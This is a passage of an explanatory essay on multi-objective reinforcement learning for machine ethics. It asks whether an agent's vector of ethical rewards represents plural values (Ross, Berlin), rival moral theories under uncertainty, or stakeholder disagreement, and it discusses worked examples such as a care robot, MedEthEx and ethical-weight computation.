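# Value pluralism and moral uncertainty as two readings of an agent's vector of ethical rewards

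## What a vector of ethical rewards is and what its components can stand for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways, also use this method, and some of them give the agent several rewards after each action, such as one number for honesty and another for avoiding harm. This list of numbers is the agent's reward vector.

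The designer of a reward vector must decide what each component measures. On the pluralist reading, the components are distinct values or duties that all matter within one moral view. On the uncertainty reading, they are the verdicts of rival moral theories, at most one of which is true. On a third reading, disagreement, they are the preferences or moral views of different people. The agent's code may be the same in all three cases, but whether the agent ought to behave the same way is a question for moral philosophy as much as for engineering.

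### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. The environment is always in one of a set of states, each describing everything that affects what can happen next. The agent picks one of the available actions, and the environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The reward function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ takes the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state in which it ended up, and returns a single real number as the reward for that step, with negative numbers representing penalties.

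A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives while following a policy, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. Because chance affects the transitions, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, or value. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

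Reward applies to a single step, while value applies to a whole course of conduct. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that an action with a negative reward is bad locally but can still be right in a wider sense, because it can belong to the optimal policy. An injection that hurts today but prevents an infection next week would be an example.

### From one reward to several

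A single reward function combines every consideration for or against an action into one number. Knoks and Slavkovik find this odd as a picture of morality, or even of self-interest, because it leaves only one respect in which an action can be good. Yet an action can be good in one respect and bad in another, as when smoking a cigarette gives the smoker immediate pleasure but harms her health, or when a run is uncomfortable but healthy. People also ordinarily think that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which fits poorly with numbers that can always be summed. Using several reward functions eases the difficulty because each can represent a different moral reason or a different respect in which an action is good.

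Engineers adopted the same structure for practical reasons. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers usually handle several goals. For a reservoir with a power plant, the designer might put a large penalty on floods, a reward on electricity and a smaller penalty on unmet demand for irrigation, then train the agent and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. This procedure tests only a few of the possible settings. It also leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that a government or the people living by the reservoir should decide, and it makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain. Suppose a robot has smashed a vase. If it has one reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the total value by, say, 3.451 units. With separate components, it could show that swerving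 would have spared the vase but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%, and its owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority given to the dog.

The model with several rewards is the multi-objective Markov decision process. States, actions, transition probabilities and discounting stay as they were, and only the reward function changes:

$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

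Here $d \geq 2$ is the number of components. Each step now gives $d$ numbers, and returns add up component by component, so the value of a policy is also a list of $d$ numbers. Later work has kept this definition. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) builds on it in an overview of ways to align AI with plural values and interests, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes such models as a popular choice in machine ethics.

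A single reward ranks all policies by their values, but a vector of rewards can leave some policies unranked. If one policy has the value (7, 3) and another (5, 2), the first is better in both components, so it is better regardless of how the components compare in importance. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. Neither of two policies with values (7, 3) and (5, 6) dominates the other, because each is better in one component. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires further information about how to prioritise the components.

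### Turning the vector into a choice

Aggregation is any procedure that turns the components into one choice. It could be a vote among the components or a strict ranking, as in a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, where the agent first maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value and then the reward for the next. The most common device is a scalarisation function, which many authors call a utility function. This is a formula $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ that turns the vector into a single number to be maximised. Fixing $u$ gives every policy one score, which makes the ordering of policies complete again.

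A scalarisation function is linear if it is a weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Hayes and colleagues define the weights as positive numbers that sum to 1, each specifying how much one unit of its component contributes to the total. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car approaching a speed bump. Its passenger has a bad back and little money, is not in a hurry, and gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. Braking yields the reward vector (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), for a total of −0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1. Accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1), for a total of 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, so the car should brake. For a passenger in a rush, the reward vectors would be the same, but with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 the totals would be −0.07 for braking and 3.88 for accelerating,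 so the car should accelerate.

Weighted sums are popular partly because they are technically convenient. Weighting the rewards before adding them up over time gives the same result as weighting the totals, so the designer can apply the weights at every step and train an ordinary agent with one reward. Other formulas lack this property. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery truck with two clients, which receives (1, 0) for a delivery to the first and (0, 1) for a delivery to the second, and whose owner wants to neglect neither. A natural choice for $u$ is the smaller of the two totals, which is 5 after ten deliveries split evenly. But the same formula gives 0 for each separate delivery, whichever client receives it. Vamplew and colleagues stress that the designer has to apply a non-linear $u$ to the accumulated return, which makes learning harder.

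### A care robot with two ethical rewards

Suppose a home-care robot finds that its patient has skipped her medication. It can tell her doctor, say nothing, or try to persuade her to take it. The designers have given each option two scores, one for wellbeing and one for autonomy (her control over her own life and treatment). The episode ends after one choice, so the reward vector is also the return.

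| Option | Wellbeing | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 |
| Keep silent | 0 | 10 |
| Persuade | 4 | 4 |

No option dominates another. Persuade, for example, does worse than Report on wellbeing (4 against 10) but better on autonomy (4 against 0). All three options lie on the Pareto front, and the robot must aggregate the rewards in some way before it can act.

On the pluralist reading, the patient's health and her say over her own treatment both matter, so both columns bear on what the robot ought to do. The twentieth-century philosophers W. D. Ross and Isaiah Berlin defended views of this general kind. The 0 in the first row means that reporting secures nothing of one real value, though it secures a good deal of another. Someone who holds this view is sure that autonomy counts but may well be unsure how much weight it should get in the trade-off between the columns.

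On the uncertainty reading, the first column contains the verdicts of a theory on which only wellbeing counts morally, and the second contains those of a theory on which only autonomy does. At most one of these theories is true, and both may be false. If the wellbeing theory is true, the second column records what a mistaken theory recommends, and nothing it describes matters in itself. The 0 in the first row means that, according to the autonomy theory, nothing counts in favour of reporting. The designer needs to decide how far to believe each theory, and she can express that as a credence, the probability she gives to the theory's being true.

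Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied this second picture to reinforcement learning and trained agents on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem. They give each theory $i$ a function $W_i(s, a, s')$ for its choice-worthiness, meaning how strongly the theory favours taking action $a$ in state $s$ when state $s'$ results. They treat this function as analogous to an ordinary reward function, which has the same form, so $d$ of these functions together make a vector reward. They note the similarity to multi-objective models but say the underlying assumptions differ, because credences suggest that only one of the reward functions may be the true one. That assumption comes from interpreting the credences as degrees of belief, not from the functions $W_i$.

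### What the formalism does not record

Two designers could give the care-robot table to the same learning program, even though one is a pluralist about wellbeing and autonomy and the other is undecided between the two theories. The program takes in states, actions, probabilities and numbers. The column headings are there for human readers and don't affect the computation. Both designers would therefore get the same value vectors and the same Pareto front, and if they chose the same scalarisation function, they would also get the same ranking of policies.

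We cannot tell from the weights which reading is intended either. Trade-off weights, as defined above, are positive and sum to 1. Credences also meet both conditions when the list of theories is complete and every theory on it has some chance of being true. A designer who enters 0.5 and 0.5 may mean that a unit of wellbeing counts exactly as much as a unit of autonomy, or that she finds the two theories equally likely. Someone could accept either claim while rejecting the other.

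The disagreement reading uses the same notation. Vamplew and colleagues propose in one place that each component stand for a value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, and in another that each stand for a stakeholder, so that $d$ is the number of people. The care robot's two columns could equally hold the preferences of the patient's daughter, who wants her mother healthy, and of the patient, who wants to be left alone. They also sketch a combined scheme, in which the components stand for values and each person has their own utility function over them. In that scheme, the disagreement between people is represented in the aggregation rather than in the vector.

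Credences can also differ in meaning. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) model each moral theory as a function from actions to real numbers and use the credence in it to represent the share of people who endorse it. If half of a population prefers a deontological evaluation and half a consequentialist one, each theory gets a credence of 0.5. They add that the same figures can express one individual's relative confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer set credences from her own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. Because a popular theory can be false, its share of supporters is at best evidence for the probability that it is true, and on the disagreement reading that probability may not matter at all.

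A designer who wants the model to include an interpretation of its reward vector has to add something to the vector. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) provides part of what is needed. Its model contains a set of moral considerations, which are sources of morally relevant information such as utilities or duties, and a separate set of moral theories, whose judgements are based on those considerations. In the paper's example, a diabetic, Hal, has lost his insulin and can take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If each death counts as −10, and taking the insulin carries a 15% risk that Hal alone dies, a 15% risk that Carla alone dies and a 10% risk that both die, the expected utility of taking it is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. The model assigns this −5 to the consideration of utility and separately specifies that act-utilitarianism, under which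 each act is judged by its consequences for overall welfare, relies on that consideration. A reward vector alone would contain the −5 without this information.

The theories are then ranked, with ties allowed. According to Kolker and colleagues, stakeholders may use this ranking to express either a preference among the theories or uncertainty about them, and the ranking has the same form in both cases.

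## Components as several genuine values

Suppose the care robot is right to report its patient's skipped medication to her doctor. If wellbeing and autonomy are both real values, something of value is still lost, because the patient has less say over her own treatment. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known version of this kind of view in *The Right and the Good* (1930).

### Ross's prima facie duties

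Ross was arguing against the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. On that theory, he complained, other people matter only as possible recipients of benefits, when they may also be our friends, our creditors or people to whom we have made promises. He thought that relations like these create duties of their own, and he listed seven kinds:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not lying
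- reparation, or making up for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude, or returning the services of others
- justice, which for Ross meant seeing that happiness goes to people in line with merit
- beneficence, or making other people's lives better
- self-improvement, in virtue or in intelligence
- non-maleficence, or not harming others

He did not claim that the list was complete.

Ross called these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our duty if it had no other morally significant features. What we actually ought to do depends on all the features together. Ross apologised for the phrase because it means "at first sight", which suggests an appearance that may be illusory, and he meant an objective fact about the act. He compared a prima facie duty to a force such as gravity, which gives a body a tendency to move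 in one direction, though its actual movement depends on every force acting on it. A prima facie duty that is outweighed is still present, just as gravity still pulls on a book lying on a table.

Ross offered no fixed ranking of the duties because he thought no general rule could state how stringent each one is compared with the others. He did allow some rough generalisations, such as that promises carry a great deal of weight and that the duty not to harm people is normally stronger than the duty to benefit them. But he thought a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose gives way if breaking it would prevent a serious accident. In another of his examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thought we should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking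 it. No fixed ranking of fidelity and beneficence fits both of these judgments.

Ross thought that judgement has to settle each conflict between duties. He held that the general principles are self-evident to anyone who has reflected on them enough, but that our view of what to do in a particular case is never more than a considered opinion. We study the situation until we come to think that one duty is more pressing than the others, and the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Ross's theory gives the designer of a reward vector its components and implies that there is a right answer about how they compare in each case, but it provides no formula for finding that answer.

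The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) classes Ross as a foundational pluralist, someone who believes in several values or principles at the most basic level. Nearly everyone is a pluralist in the weaker sense of agreeing that many different things are good. Even a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, could give a robot separate rewards for health and friendship and treat both as sources of pleasure. The right weights would then depend on how much pleasure each source produces, which is an empirical question. For Ross, the weights cannot be settled this way, because there is no further quantity that all the duties produce.

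### Berlin, and pluralism in politics

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin put more stress on what is lost when values conflict. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he rejected the old belief that all good things must be compatible. He thought that liberty and equality are both ultimate values, and that a society that wants more of one may have to accept less of the other. Thirty years later, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he wrote that complete freedom for wolves means death for lambs, and concluded that "we are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss". Ross expected a conflict of duties to have a right answer even if we can't be certain of it, whereas Berlin thought some conflicts between values have no reasoned resolution.

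Berlin, whose main interest was in politics, is associated with both political pluralism and value pluralism, which are easy to confuse. Political pluralism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, concerns how far a government may restrict people's freedom to live by their own values. A person can favour toleration without believing that there are several ultimate values. Believing in several ultimate values also doesn't require thinking that every system of values is equally true. The pluralist reading of a reward vector needs only the claim that there are several ultimate values, which would apply even to a person living alone. Political pluralism bears more on the disagreement reading, where the components belong to different people.

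### Comparing values without a common value

Monists, who hold that there is only one ultimate value, object that if the gain in the patient's wellbeing outweighs the loss of her autonomy, it seems there must be more of something on one side than on the other. That something looks like the one real value, with wellbeing and autonomy as two ways of getting it. Without it, putting wellbeing first looks arbitrary. Monists also argue that their view explains more, since a bare list of values doesn't explain why each value belongs on it. Patricia Marino replies in *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* (2015) that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if there really are several values.

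The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the objection rested on an assumption about rationality that was "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". People weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without first converting both into a third value. Ruth Chang distinguishes two claims that are often confused. Two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds, not even a rough "better than". Values that lack a common unit may therefore still be comparable.

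Pluralists still have to explain what makes a comparison correct. Many appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the trained judgement of a good person, who sees what matters most in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may leave the comparison unexplained unless they can say what the wise person is responding to. Others look for a broader standard that is not itself one more value. Michael Stocker, for instance, imagines choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. The pleasure of one and the understanding from the other may be hard to compare directly, but we can ask which would make for a better day. Chang similarly holds that we compare values in terms of a more comprehensive value that has them as parts. It is hard to say, though, how this broader value fixes the weights of its parts. A martini's proportions of gin and vermouth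 are set by definition, but a definition would not explain why wellbeing should count for more than autonomy when a patient skips her pills.

I think the pluralists are right that comparison doesn't require a common value, since we constantly make such comparisons and can give reasons for them. But they have shown only that a correct trade-off weight could exist, and the designer of the care robot needs to know what it is.

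### What this reading asks of aggregation

On the pluralist reading, the trade-off weights are part of the moral view itself. Giving wellbeing a weight of 0.6 and autonomy a weight of 0.4 means claiming that two units of wellbeing make up for losing three units of autonomy. Someone who rejects those numbers disagrees about morality, just as someone who would break the promise in Ross's example for one extra unit of good disagrees with Ross.

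The weights may also vary with context. Chang's example is a conflict between one's own interests and the duty to help an innocent victim. That the victim is far away may weaken the duty in some circumstances and make no difference in others. In the robot's case, the patient's autonomy might count for less against her health if she had agreed in advance to have her medication monitored. This kind of variation is easy to build in as long as the state $s$ includes the relevant facts. The designer replaces each fixed weight $w_i$ with a function of the state, and the reward at each step becomes

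$$r(s, a, s') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i(s)\, R_i(s, a, s').$$

As with fixed weights, an ordinary learning algorithm can handle this. The formula multiplies how much autonomy is at stake by how much autonomy matters, so the agent would behave the same way even if, as a critic might say, the patient's consent changes only how much is at stake.

Interaction between values is a bigger problem. According to Chang, adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else may make the life worse overall if it upsets the balance between pleasure and the other goods in it. G. E. Moore, a monist, had already called such wholes organic unities, because their value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. A weighted sum can't represent them, and choosing another formula won't help if the better option has already been discarded. Suppose one life scores 5 for knowledge and 5 for pleasure, and another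 scores 5 and 9. The second Pareto-dominates the first, so an algorithm that keeps only the Pareto front would discard the first. If Chang is right, the first may have been the better life.

In *Dimensions of Value* (2023), Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz propose that if the extra pleasure makes a life worse by spoiling its balance, then balance is also a dimension of value, and the original list was incomplete. In the example, the designer could add a third component that penalises imbalance, so that the lives score (5, 5, 0) and (5, 9, −4). Neither life then dominates the other. A pluralist designer can therefore keep using Pareto dominance, but only if her vector has a component for every way an option can be better or worse, including ways that depend on how the other components combine.

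Some pluralists would reject representing values as rewards at all. Elizabeth Anderson denies that choosing between goods generally requires ranking them on a common scale. A parent who loves several children tries to give each what is due, rather than maximizing a total and trading one child for another. Christine Swanton similarly argues that some values call for respect or protection rather than for producing as much of them as we can. A reward is a quantity to be collected, so on these views it misrepresents some of the values it stands for, whatever weights the designer chooses.

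### What is still owed afterwards

Ross thought that we may be right to break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress. He wrote that we still recognise the duty to keep it, and so we feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction". He thought we also have a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what we still owe, and what it is fitting to regret, after rightly overriding a genuine duty.

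In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams argued that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires, rather than conflicts between beliefs, in that they can leave regret. If I discover that two of my beliefs cannot both be true and decide in favour of one, I give up the other entirely. If I want two things and can have only one, the desire I don't satisfy may survive as regret for what I missed. Williams's example was Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Agamemnon might be convinced that he acted for the best and still lie awake at night, and we would not think him irrational for it. A theory has trouble explaining this if it holds that the losing duty was never a duty at all.

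The contrast closely matches the two readings of a reward vector. On the uncertainty reading, a conflict between components resembles a conflict between beliefs, and the agent owes nothing on account of a false theory.

The usual reply to Williams is that regret shows only something about psychology. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) explains regret in this way. A good upbringing instils firm habits, such as a strong aversion to breaking promises, because people with such habits generally do better than people who calculate each time. Someone with this aversion will feel bad even on the rare occasion when breaking a promise is right, and we may think better of her for it. Her good upbringing explains the feeling, so we need not suppose that any duty survived.

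Monists can also allow that some regret is rational. In Thomas Hurka's example, we can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Giving the ten is right, but we can rationally regret that the first person gets nothing, even if pleasure is the only value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this isn't a *moral* loss on the monist's own view, since what matters morally is the pleasure, not who has it. Hurka could answer that people confuse moral with non-moral regret, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

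Ross's duty to make amends is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone agrees that he may do this but owes the owner compensation, and he would owe it even if he felt no regret. The example shows that a right choice can leave a debt, which affects how an agent should be built. It doesn't prove that there are several ultimate values, because a utilitarian can defend a rule of paying compensation by its good effects.

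### Why a remainder requires memory

An ordinary policy chooses an action based only on the current state. Suppose the robot reported the patient against her wishes on Monday, and by Tuesday she has taken her medication and her doctor knows what happened. In a second version, the pharmacist told the doctor, and everything else on Tuesday is the same. If the state contains only present facts about the patient, her pills and her doctor, the two Tuesdays are the same state, so the policy must treat them alike. But the robot owes her an apology only in the first version. So the designer has to add to the state a record of what the robot overrode.

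The record has to include what the robot gave up as well as the rewards it collected, because a score of 0 for autonomy might mean that the robot overrode the patient's wishes or that no available option would have respected them. One simple method is to subtract each component of the chosen option from the best score available for that component. In the care-robot example, Report scores 0 for autonomy and the best option scores 10, so the robot would record a shortfall of 10 and reduce it as it made amends. On its own, this rule is too strict because it requires amends for every missed benefit, so a robot that helped one stranger would owe amends to all the others. The designer also needs to specify which losses violate a duty to someone. She must keep the components separate in the record, since the robot could not work out from a single total what it should apologise for.

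In *AI Apology* (2023), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues built an agent that apologises. It pursues a main task while trying to avoid two kinds of side effect. After acting, it assesses whether the person affected disliked what it did and which side effect was the likely cause. It then apologises by acknowledging the behaviour, explaining it and stating how it will act in future, and it adjusts its priorities accordingly. In several test set-ups the agent was almost always right about when an apology was due, and in some it then avoided the unwanted side effects completely. The group's *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) develops the adjustment of priorities further, proposing to choose among policies after training as a user's preferences change.

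This agent meets some of the requirements for a moral remainder, since it identifies the component it neglected and responds to the person affected. But it apologises for having had the wrong priorities and promises to change them. Ross's promise-breaker apologises and makes amends even though her priorities were right and she would do the same again. An agent that followed Ross's account would therefore need to repair the damage without treating its earlier choice as a mistake.

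### A medical adviser that compares duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to supply the part that Ross left to judgement. With Chris Armen they built *MedEthEx* (2006), a program that advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program describes each option by a vector, though it does not use reinforcement learning. The components are three prima facie duties from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence.

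The procedure first rates how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For example, a patient might refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life, out of a fear that makes his decision less than fully autonomous. Trying again to change his mind scores −1 for autonomy, +2 for non-maleficence and +2 for beneficence, while accepting the refusal scores +1, −2 and −2. The program works with the differences between these scores. Trying again is 2 points worse on autonomy and 4 points better on each of the other duties.

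The ratings allowed for 18 possible cases of this dilemma. The team gave the program four of them as training examples, each with the option that ethicists agree is right, and the same four with the options reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program then used inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules consistent with a set of examples. It learned that a worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. In points, trying again may score at most 2 lower than accepting the refusal on autonomy, and must score at least 1 higher on non-maleficence or 3 higher on beneficence. If the man refused the antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief, accepting his refusal would score +2 for autonomy, 3 points more than trying again, so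 the worker should accept his decision. The learned principle also gave the answer that ethicists favour in the other 14 cases.

This is close to Ross's view in some ways. No duty always takes priority, and the comparison depends on how seriously each one is at stake. The program replaces the wise person's perception with a rule drawn from expert verdicts, and unlike perception, the rule can be inspected. But 18 cases of a single dilemma are a small test, and people make much of the moral judgment before the program starts. Someone has to decide whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and that decision often determines the program's answer. The program also stops once it has given its advice, so it keeps no record of any duty that the advice violates.

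The Andersons later applied a related principle to a small robot that reminds patients to take their medication and decides when to notify an overseer. Their *GenEth* (2014) helps an ethicist work out principles for other dilemmas in the same way. In 2019, they and Vincent Berenz used it for a robot that chooses among tasks in elderly care.

### Computing an ethical weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) try to guarantee that a learning agent behaves ethically. Their paper, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, gives a method for finding how heavily to weight an ethical reward against the agent's own task. They regard virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics as complementary and want a definition of moral value that suits all three, so their method is closer to the pluralist reading than to one that treats the theories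 as rivals.

The method takes two inputs. One is an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward covers only the agent's task. The other is a moral value, which consists of a set of norms and a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The agent receives a penalty of −1 each time it breaks a norm and a positive reward for each praiseworthy action. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted get 0. Together, these amounts form the ethical reward, which is a separate component of the vector.

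The test environment is a small grid called the Public Civility Game. Two agents are on their way to work, and a piece of garbage blocks the learning agent's path. The learning agent can throw the garbage aside, which hurts the other agent if it lands on that agent's spot, or carry it to a bin. The norm prohibits hitting the other agent, and using the bin is praiseworthy. The learning agent receives a task reward of 20 for arriving at work and −1 for every other step.

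The algorithm first computes the convex hull, meaning all the policies that would be best for some choice of positive weights. The hull here contains three policies, and the table shows the expected discounted return of each.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm only | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
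| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The next step is to pick out the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical returns. The algorithm then looks for the smallest ethical weight $w$ at which the more ethical one wins, with the weight on the task fixed at 1:

$$0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, \quad \text{so} \quad w > \frac{1.43 - 0.59}{0.24 - 0.12} = 7.$$

The designer can now combine the two rewards with a weight slightly above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used 7.1, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to take the garbage to the bin.

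They prove that the method works for any finite decision process in which at least one policy obeys every norm and collects as much praise as possible. Every optimal policy for the combined reward will then be ethical, and will do as well on the task as an ethical policy can. Established algorithms can find such a policy given enough training. But the condition rules out exactly the cases that interested Ross and Berlin, because it assumes that the norms never force a choice between them. The paper explicitly sets moral dilemmas aside. It also deals with only one moral value at a time, so the only conflict it considers is between civility and getting to work.

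The ethical weight must exceed 7 for good behaviour to bring the agent the most reward in this particular environment, so 7 is not a trade-off weight in the pluralist's sense either. If the designer doubled all the task rewards, the numerator in the fraction would double and the ethical weight would have to exceed 14, although civility would matter as much as before.

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to several values in a fixed order of priority. The agent's own task counts as one of these values, called achievement, and may not come first. A policy is ethical if it maximises the values in that order. The researchers prove that in any finite environment some set of positive weights reproduces this strict ordering, and they find the smallest suitable weights by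 linear programming, a technique for optimising a sum subject to constraints.

They tested it on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. They ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The convex hull contained 14 policies, and the method produced weights of 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for achievement. With these weights, the car learned to avoid every pedestrian and every bump, but its return for achievement was 6 out of a possible 10.

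Safety ranks highest here but has the lowest weight. Hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each carry a penalty of 10 points, which become 5.5 and 7.5 after weighting. This does no harm on the test map, where the car can avoid both. But with the same weighted rewards on a road where the car had to do one or the other, all else being equal, it would hit the pedestrian. The guarantee doesn't extend to that road, because the algorithm has to compute new weights for each environment. Reading these weights as measures of how much the values matter would therefore reverse their moral ranking.

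Recomputing can also be slow. Finding the convex hull took almost five hours with seven values and just over 800,000 states, and over ten hours for most of the larger problems with more values. Once the hull is available, applying a new order of priority takes only a fraction of a second. But Ross refused to give a fixed order, and this method cannot let achievement override a trivial comfort but not a serious one unless the designer builds that difference into the rewards.

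### Agents built on moral reasons

A more recent proposal does not use ethical rewards to decide what is right. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis from April 2025, describes a delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, and a person in the water is a reason to go to the rescue. The robot stores these reasons as rules that lead from a fact to an obligation, with an order of priority for when it can't fulfil both obligations. It starts with no rules. When it fails to meet an obligation, a "moral judge" (another program in the experiments) tells it what it should have done and the reason for it, and the robot adds the rule or changes the order. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning then carry out the delivery or the rescue, and a filter blocks movements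 that would push somebody off the bridge.

One of the thesis's two criticisms of numerical rewards is that they commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences, because the numbers attach to changes in the state of the world. This seems too strong. A reward function takes the action as one of its inputs, so a designer can penalise lying as such, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues penalise breaches of norms this way. But part of the criticism survives, because returns add up over time. With little discounting, an agent that loses one point per broken promise will break a promise today to avoid breaking two next week. Many people who take promises seriously think this gets the duty to keep them wrong.

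The other criticism is that nobody decides how the robot should resolve moral conflicts. Whether it pushes one person off the bridge to save another depends on how the expected penalties and rewards happen to add up. In contrast, the reason-based robot has an explicit order of priority that a person can read and correct. The experiments give this criticism some support. When the thesis applied the 2022 method to the bridge, the required ethical weight was 0.53 if the robot always started from the same place, and 3.56 if it had to behave ethically from every possible position. The higher figure came from a position in which the robot was about to complete its delivery and had to turn back for a rescue.

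The results were less favourable to the reason-based approach when both kinds of robot faced the same dilemma. The judge had taught the reason-based robot to put rescue first. Over 1,000 runs, it rescued someone in all 631 runs in which a person was in the water, but it pushed someone off the bridge in exactly the 44 runs where it detected a conflict. A robot trained on weighted rewards carried out 874 rescues and pushed nobody, because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The comparison is not quite even. The weighted-reward robot had learned the workings of one particular map and even waited where the person was going to fall in, whereas the judge's rule was meant for someone who does not know how long a drowning person will stay afloat.

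Still, the robot kept putting rescue first when rescue became less likely to succeed. In a version with chance events, each run began with the conflict, and pushing past a person had a 50% chance of knocking them into the water. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and knocked 456 people in. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it completed 413 rescues and knocked in 450 people. The logic the thesis builds on has a version with context-dependent priorities, but the prototype uses a fixed order. Someone exercising the judgement Ross had in mind would presumably want to know how likely the rescue was to succeed.

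When the robot has pushed a person into the water on its way to save someone else, it often rescues the person it pushed first, because it has learned to start with whoever is nearest. This looks like making amends, but the robot keeps no record of having pushed them.

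## Components as rival moral theories

Suppose the care robot's designer is not a pluralist. She knows every relevant fact about the patient who skipped her pills, including how the illness will develop and how the patient will feel if the robot reports her. The designer still doesn't know what the robot should do, because she can't decide between a theory on which only wellbeing counts and one on which only autonomy does.

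Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. They think most of us should be uncertain about contested moral questions because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In psychological studies, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

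A rival theory can recognise more than one value. Alice may be sure that her enjoyment and the children's health both matter but unsure how to weigh them. For a pluralist in this position, the rival theories are complete pluralist views, one for each set of trade-off weights. The care robot's two theories are a simpler case.

### Credence and expected choice-worthiness

The designer needs a number for her credence in each theory (how probable she thinks it is) and one for the choice-worthiness of each option on each theory (how strong the reasons for choosing the option are if that theory is true). Some theories only rank the options, while others also imply how much better one option is than another.

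If all the theories are of this more informative kind, and if a unit means the same on each of them (a large assumption), the designer can calculate the expected choice-worthiness of an option $a$:

$$EC(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \, CW_i(a)$$

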